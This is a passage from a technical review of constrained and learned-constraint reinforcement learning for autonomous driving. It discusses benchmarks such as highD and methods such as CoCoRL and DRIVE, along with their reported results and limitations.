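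The researchers tested the method at one CARLA intersection with a cyclist who sometimes ran the red light, a vehicle following 1 metre behind and another alongside. Using the method, the car collided in 9% of about 100 test episodes, compared with 23% for PPO-Lagrangian and 44% for unconstrained PPO. It was faster than PPO-Lagrangian, averaging 13.3 km/h against 11.2, but less comfortable, with the most abrupt changes of acceleration of any method tested. Another variant of PPO-Lagrangian collided in 16.5% of episodes, but with so few episodes, the difference from 9% could be due to chance.

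Lian and colleagues use the weights only in training and remove them before the car drives. The finished policy can respond differently to a cyclist and a tailgater depending on the situation, but its priorities can't adjust to new traffic and may not suit it. For example, the danger from behind may deserve a higher priority where heavy lorries often follow closely.

### Mapping new roads onto familiar ones

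Yan and colleagues keep the constraint fixed and convert each new road layout into the two-lane model that their motorway filter uses. When the car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road, the system builds one model from the middle and left lanes and another from the middle and right lanes. It then follows the model whose action has the higher estimated reward. If a vehicle ahead straddles a lane line, the filter requires a safe distance to the vehicles ahead in both lanes.

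When a position in the model has no real vehicle within range, the system inserts an imaginary one at the edge of that range. The policy therefore always receives 29 numbers, whether the car is on a two-lane road, a wider motorway or a slip road. Yan and colleagues report that the system was safer and more efficient than earlier methods in two-lane traffic, and that it extends naturally to the other layouts.

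Someone still has to mark where the slip road ends and the merging zone begins. The system also takes every vehicle's exact position and speed from the simulator. The mapping doesn't cover junctions, and a two-lane model can't represent a vehicle that crosses the ego vehicle's path.

### Language models that interpret the scene

A model trained on images and text could reduce this manual work by recognising roadworks, a turn signal or a stopped school bus without a separate rule for each. Rong and colleagues describe three ways of using such models. SimLingo explores hazards in advance to restrict the car's actions. SafeAuto corrects proposed actions using traffic rules written in formal logic, and Hybrid-Driving uses a graph of facts about the changing scene to keep a language model's reasoning accurate.

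All three had success rates within two percentage points of Brain-SAD's at both single junctions. But the researchers gave the models information about the surrounding vehicles from SUMO, so the tests show little about how well they would recognise danger through a car's cameras. Yan and colleagues warn that a language model has only an indirect connection to the physical scene and may invent constraints or possible actions, particularly in rare events. Such a model could therefore replace many handwritten definitions but still misread unfamiliar traffic, where the car needs it most.

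## Constraints learned from demonstrations or carried across tasks

Human drivers slow down on crowded roads and leave more space behind a lorry, often without being able to state the rule they follow. A program could learn such rules from recordings of safe driving, so nobody would have to set thresholds for each kind of traffic. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a motorway merge, where drivers accept a short gap in good weather when traffic is slow and congested but need a longer one in bad weather when traffic is fast and sparse.

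### Inferring a rule from what drivers avoid

Ordinary constrained training starts with a constraint and produces a policy. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning starts with recorded behaviour and works back to the constraint, in a loop:

1. Train a policy to maximise a known reward, with no constraint.
2. Compare its behaviour with the recordings, and assign a cost to things the policy does but the drivers don't.
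3. Train the policy again under this inferred constraint.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the policy drives like the people in the recordings.

Suppose the reward is for arriving quickly. The first policy follows other cars at 10 metres, while the recorded drivers stay 40 metres back. The drivers could have arrived sooner by following more closely, so the program infers that a constraint forbids it and assigns a cost to short gaps.

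This inference depends on knowing the reward. If the drivers stayed back because they were in no hurry, the inferred safety rule is actually a preference. Many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same driving, so most methods assume that the reward is known and infer only the constraint.

Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version in which the cost is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of time steps spent close to another car. Leaving out a tolerance term, the rule for updating each weight is

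new weight = max(0, old weight + β × (policy's average − drivers' average))

where β is a small step size. If the policy spends 50 steps per trip close behind other cars, the drivers spend 10 and β is 0.01, the weight rises by 0.4. (In harder tasks, a neural network learns the features as well.)

This is almost the same as the rule for the Lagrange multiplier, with the drivers' average in place of the cost limit. The learned constraint therefore depends on the recorded traffic, just as a chosen limit depends on the training traffic. Drivers might average 2 close steps per trip on a quiet motorway and 30 on a busy one. A constraint learned from the quiet recordings would then be very hard to satisfy on the busy road, even for a car that drove exactly as people do there.

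### The highD benchmark and its thresholds

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first common test for these methods. It includes a driving task built from the highD motorway recordings, divided into 3,041 scenarios. In each scenario, the program controls one car while the others follow their recorded paths. The program has to learn a hidden constraint from demonstrations, either a speed limit of 40 metres per second or a minimum distance of 20 metres from other vehicles.

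The demonstrations are drives recorded from a PPO-Lagrangian agent that was trained with the constraint specified, keeping only those in which it committed no violation. The programs being tested had to recover the constraint from these drives. Demonstrations from human drivers would have left no correct answer to score against, because nobody knows the exact constraints that people obey when driving.

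The table gives the share of test drives in which each method's policy broke the hidden constraint.

| Method | How it learns the constraint | Speed | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GACL | Penalises the reward for actions unlike the expert's | 14% | 19% |
| BC2L | Trains a classifier to tell the expert's actions from the policy's | 33% | 33% |
| MECL | Finds the constraint that makes the expert's driving most probable | 31% | 41% |
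| VICRL | Like MECL, but estimates a range of possible constraints | 24% | 31% |

The standard deviations are between 9 and 17 percentage points, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. GACL had the lowest violation rates, but its car left the road much more often than the other methods' cars did. Liu and colleagues also report that the methods were poor at preventing collisions, especially under the distance constraint.

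The two thresholds are looser than ordinary safety advice. Traffic in highD averages about 30 metres per second, so a two-second gap is 60 metres, while a 20-metre gap is two thirds of a second. The researchers tried requiring 40 or 60 metres, but the agent given the rule repeatedly drove off the road to maintain its distance. They also tried speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second, but many recorded cars were already going faster than that when their scenario began, so the controlled car broke the limit before taking its first action.

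Baert and colleagues, who used the benchmark a year later, call the thresholds arbitrary. That is a little harsh, since the benchmark's creators compared several values and chose ones that an agent could usually satisfy. But they chose them to make the test workable, not because 20 metres is a safe distance at motorway speed. Baert and colleagues also point out that the starting state sometimes violates even the final thresholds, so no method can bring the violation rate to zero, even for an expert trained with the true constraint. This makes the violation rates in the table hard to interpret as failures of learning.

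The benchmark also doesn't test whether learned constraints can adapt to traffic conditions, the ability that makes them attractive. Its hidden rules are the same at every speed and traffic density, so a method could score well without learning that the right gap varies. Every scenario comes from German motorways, so the scores don't show whether a learned constraint would suit another kind of road.

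A learned constraint, like an ordinary limit per episode, can depend on the length of the drive. In one formulation described by Liu and colleagues, the program estimates the probability that each action is allowed, and the cost of a drive is 1 minus the product of those probabilities. If every action has a probability of 99.9%, the cost is 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.63 after 1,000, so a limit of 0.2 would allow the short drive and forbid the long one.

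### Safe sets from drivers with different goals

Real drivers have different destinations and differ in how much they hurry, so a method that requires knowing their rewards is hard to apply. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), which does not require knowing the rewards. It assumes that all the drivers obey the same constraints and that each cost is a weighted sum of known features.

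Suppose two features matter, the seconds per trip spent too close to another vehicle and the seconds spent speeding. One safe driver averages 2 seconds too close and never speeds. Another averages 4 seconds speeding and never gets too close, and a third does neither. Nobody knows the weights on these features or the limit, but all three drivers are within the limit.

A car that drove like the first driver on half its trips and like the second on the other half would average 1 second too close and 2 speeding. Its cost would be the average of theirs, and the average of two costs within a limit is also within that limit. The same argument applies to any mixture of the three drivers. If *x* is the time too close and *y* the time speeding, the mixtures fill the triangle where neither is negative and

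2*x* + *y* ≤ 4

CoCoRL uses this inequality as its constraint and trains a policy for the new goal with an ordinary constrained reinforcement learning algorithm. The inequality allows a policy that averages 1 second of each, which scores 3, but forbids one that averages 2 seconds of each, which scores 6, although the true constraint might permit it. Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in the set is safe, and that the same demonstrations could not guarantee the safety of any larger set.

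The inequality doesn't depend on where the drivers were going. If they were all turning left or right, it still applies to a car going straight on, provided the same constraints govern that manoeuvre. It should also hold when the surrounding drivers are different, because it limits what happens to the car on average, regardless of how the traffic causes it. A policy may have to drive differently to stay inside the same triangle.

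The guarantee fails if the features omit something the true constraint depends on, or if a demonstrator was unsafe. It also requires accurate averages for each driver, and one trip provides little information about rare events. Under the paper's bound for estimated averages, a program with 10 features, 3 constraints, 200 drivers and a discount factor of 0.99 would need about 4,700 trips from each driver to be 95% sure of exceeding no limit by more than 1, where the highest possible cost is 100. This is a worst-case figure, but a drone filming a junction typically records each driver only once.

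### Why a learned penalty may not carry over

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older approach, explains recorded behaviour with a reward alone, so a dangerous action is just one that scores badly. Lindner and colleagues prove that this can be unsafe when the drivers were obeying a constraint. In the merging example at the start of this report, the best constrained policy pushed into short gaps about 21% of the time. A reward can make that mixture optimal only if pushing in and waiting score equally. But then always pushing in is also optimal, and it leads to crashes four times as often as the limit allows.

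They also prove that drivers with different goals may have no penalty in common, even if they share a constraint. Suppose one driver values a completed merge at 10 points and another, who is in a hurry, values it at 20. The first is indifferent between pushing in and waiting when the penalty is 42 points per crash, and the second when it is 84. With a shared penalty of 42, the hurried driver would always push in. The same limit of one crash in 200 merges, however, suits both drivers.

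### Tests at a simulated intersection

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL at a four-way intersection in highway-env. The hidden constraints covered speed, distance to other vehicles, crashes and leaving the road. The demonstrations were synthetic, from policies trained for different goals and driving styles under the same constraints. There were three tests:

- The car had the same kinds of goals and traffic as in the demonstrations.
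- The demonstrations contained only left and right turns, and the car had to go straight on.
- The drivers around the car were very defensive in the demonstrations and very aggressive in the test.

CoCoRL kept violations low in all three cases and earned high rewards once it had about 200 demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning earned reasonable rewards and usually avoided crashes, but it often broke the speed limit or drove too close to other vehicles. It committed many more violations when the goal changed, probably because the size of its penalty didn't suit the new reward.

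The researchers also compared CoCoRL with an idealised form of imitation, which stored the demonstrators' policies and chose whichever scored best on the new goal. Imitation did better than CoCoRL in the first test, where the stored policies suited the task. It did much worse when the car had to go straight on, because no stored policy did that, and its policies became unsafe among aggressive drivers.

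In the test with aggressive drivers, CoCoRL trained a new policy in the new traffic, while the imitator reused policies from the old traffic. The test therefore shows only that the constraint transferred, and doesn't show whether a trained policy would. An engineer using CoCoRL would still need a simulator with realistic local drivers to train a new policy before sending the car to a new city.

The experiment also used the same true constraint in both kinds of traffic, so it couldn't have detected a specification failure, such as a learned gap that is too short among aggressive drivers.

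When the safe set was small, the training algorithm sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car defaulted to standing still before the intersection, which was safe but earned no reward. Lindner and colleagues attribute these feasibility failures to the algorithm's use of random exploration to find its first acceptable policy, so a better search might reduce them. More varied demonstrations would also help by enlarging the safe set.

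### Learning constraints while imitating people

*Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories* (Saeidi Mobarakeh, Khamidehi and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that learns constraints from real human driving and trains without a simulator. The system proposes several paths for the car and gives each two scores. The first, *r*, is higher for paths that resemble what a person did. The second, *c*, runs from 0 for a path that breaks the constraint to 1 for one that satisfies it. The probability of choosing a path is proportional to *c* × e^*r*.

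Suppose an unsafe path has an *r* of 2 and a safe one has an *r* of 1. Using *r* alone, the system would choose the unsafe path 73% of the time. If it also uses *c*, and *c* is 0.05 for the unsafe path and 0.9 for the safe one, the probability falls to 13%.

The researchers trained and tested the system on inD, a dataset of drone recordings from German junctions without traffic lights, and on a dataset of motorway traffic jams. Learning a constraint against collisions reduced the collision rate from 29.6% to 22.9% on inD and from 36.9% to 30.5% in the traffic jams, but both rates are still far too high for a real car.

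The researchers, not the program, define what counts as unsafe. They label a path as a violation if it leads to a collision, leaves the mapped road or keeps the car stationary for too long when a safe path forward exists. Adding the last condition, which guards against a car that never moves, raised the distance covered on inD from 86.1% to 87.9% of the human driver's, but also raised collisions from 23.1% to 24.6%. The network learns to predict these violations, so the constraint resembles an event cost with a learned forecast. The researchers report results on each dataset separately and don't measure how well a forecast learned on one works on the other.

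### From one junction to roundabouts and motorways

In *DRIVE*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a learned constraint on other datasets. They trained their system on 80% of one inD recording, which contains 384 vehicle paths. They then tested it without retraining on a second inD recording, a roundabout from the rounD dataset and a motorway from highD.

DRIVE learns a function φ that is low for movements people often make and high for those they rarely make. It models the probability of moving from state *s* to state *s*′ as proportional to e^(−φ(*s*, *s*′)), so a movement with a φ of 0 is about 20 times (e³) as probable as one with a φ of 3. It then uses optimisation instead of a learned policy to search for the quickest path that keeps φ at or below 0.05 and obeys handwritten limits on speed, acceleration and distance to the vehicle ahead.

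The paper's main evidence of generalisation is that the car never broke the learned constraint on rounD or highD. The table gives this result and two others. The figures for the inD recordings come from the results labelled "Convex", which appear to be DRIVE's.

| Test | Broke learned constraint | Collision measure | No feasible plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| inD, training recording | 0.00% | 1.18% | not reported |
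| inD, second recording | 0.08% | 3.31% | 6.4% |
| rounD roundabout | 0.00% | 4.70% | 19.2% |
| highD motorway | 0.00% | 4.58% | 15.8% |

The claim does rest on training and testing across datasets, but the zero violations are weak evidence of safety because the test checks the plan against the same learned constraint that the planner enforces. If φ failed to recognise a danger at roundabouts, both the planner and the test would miss it. The measure also barely separates good methods from bad ones. On the two inD recordings, the three methods that Geng and colleagues used for comparison each broke the learned constraint at most 0.08% of the time.

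The collision measure is more informative, and it was about four times as high on the new datasets as on the training recording. More than half of that rise already appeared on the second inD recording, so the change of dataset explains only part of it. The paper ties this measure to a rule of staying 10 metres from the vehicle ahead, so it may include close approaches as well as impacts. A car that satisfies the learned constraint but still comes too close to others shows signs of a specification failure.

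The handwritten limits also fit the junction better than the motorway. At 30 metres per second, a car covers a 10-metre gap in a third of a second. The paper lists only one speed limit, 13.9 metres per second, which is less than half the average speed in highD. It doesn't explain how the motorway tests dealt with this.

Feasibility failures were two to three times as common on the new datasets. On the motorway, the planner treated the required distance as a line across the whole road, so the car could never overtake. At roundabouts, tight bends and varying speeds made it harder to find a path that satisfied every limit. Both problems come from how the planner represents distance, and a better φ wouldn't solve them.

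The planner also received the complete future path of the vehicle ahead, which a real car wouldn't have. It took an average of 10 to 23 seconds per plan. The tests therefore show whether rules from one junction can describe acceptable paths elsewhere in hindsight, but not whether a car could follow them when it has to predict what other drivers will do. Geng and colleagues ran no other method on rounD or highD, so it is unclear whether DRIVE transfers better than a simple fixed rule.

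### Transfer between robots

Some of the clearest examples of transferring a learned constraint come from simulated robots, not driving. Baert and colleagues learned a cost function from a four-legged robot that had to stay out of a region behind its starting point. They used it to train the same robot with two legs disabled, and a simple point-shaped robot rewarded for moving in a circle. In both cases, their cost function led to fewer violations and higher rewards than cost functions learned with three earlier methods, though the improvement over one of those methods was slight.

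The forbidden region was in the same place for every robot, so a function that learned its location would work for all of them. But a safe gap in traffic depends on the speed and behaviour of other vehicles, which differ from road to road. Baert and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests mostly use simple constraints such as forbidden locations, and call for tests in which the constraint depends on several objects.

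In simple grid worlds, Liu and colleagues found that the learned forbidden area was usually larger than the true one. A driving constraint with the same fault would make the car too cautious. When they added violations to the demonstrations for a simulated running robot, the learned policies broke the true constraint more often. Recordings of human drivers include tailgating and speeding, so a program that treats every recorded driver as safe could learn to permit both.

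### Training for a family of tasks

Another approach, constrained meta-learning, trains a policy on a range of constrained tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Each task might be a merge with its own traffic density and cost limit. An inner loop adapts a shared policy to one task over a few episodes, with the aim of keeping the cost within that task's limit. An outer loop uses the results from across the tasks to adjust the shared policy so that the next round of adaptation works better.

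Suppose a policy only sets the headway, the three training tasks require at least 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds, and each update can change the headway by 0.25 seconds. A shared starting policy of 1.5 seconds is within two updates of every task's minimum, but it violates the constraint in the strictest task until the car has made both updates. Starting at 2 seconds avoids any violation, but the car then needs four updates to drive efficiently in the easiest task. An outer loop that counts only constraint violations after adaptation could produce the first policy, so a designer who wants the car to be safe from its first episode must also count violations during adaptation.

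A guarantee of safety at test time has to rest on an assumption about the new task, usually that it comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. If every training task was a motorway merge, the guarantee doesn't cover a junction. In the example, the car is safe from the start on a new merge that requires 1.8 seconds, but a merge that requires 3 seconds is outside the range, and the car would violate its constraint until it had made four updates.

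An experienced policy can also act as a teacher while another policy learns in new traffic, by suggesting actions or taking control when the learner seems about to do something dangerous. This can prevent crashes during training if the teacher detects the danger. Suppose the teacher takes over when it estimates a crash risk above 5%. If it was trained among drivers who brake for merging cars, it might estimate a 2% risk for a gap where the risk in the new traffic is 8%, and would let the learner continue.

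Adversarial training prepares a policy for changes within a chosen range by searching for the conditions that raise its cost most. The policy has to stay within its cost limit while an opponent interferes, perhaps by distorting the car's sensor readings or controlling the vehicle ahead. An opponent that brakes harder than ordinary drivers would train the policy to keep a longer gap. Like the RSS following distance, that gap wastes road space wherever nobody brakes that hard. The designer still has to decide in advance how badly other drivers might behave.
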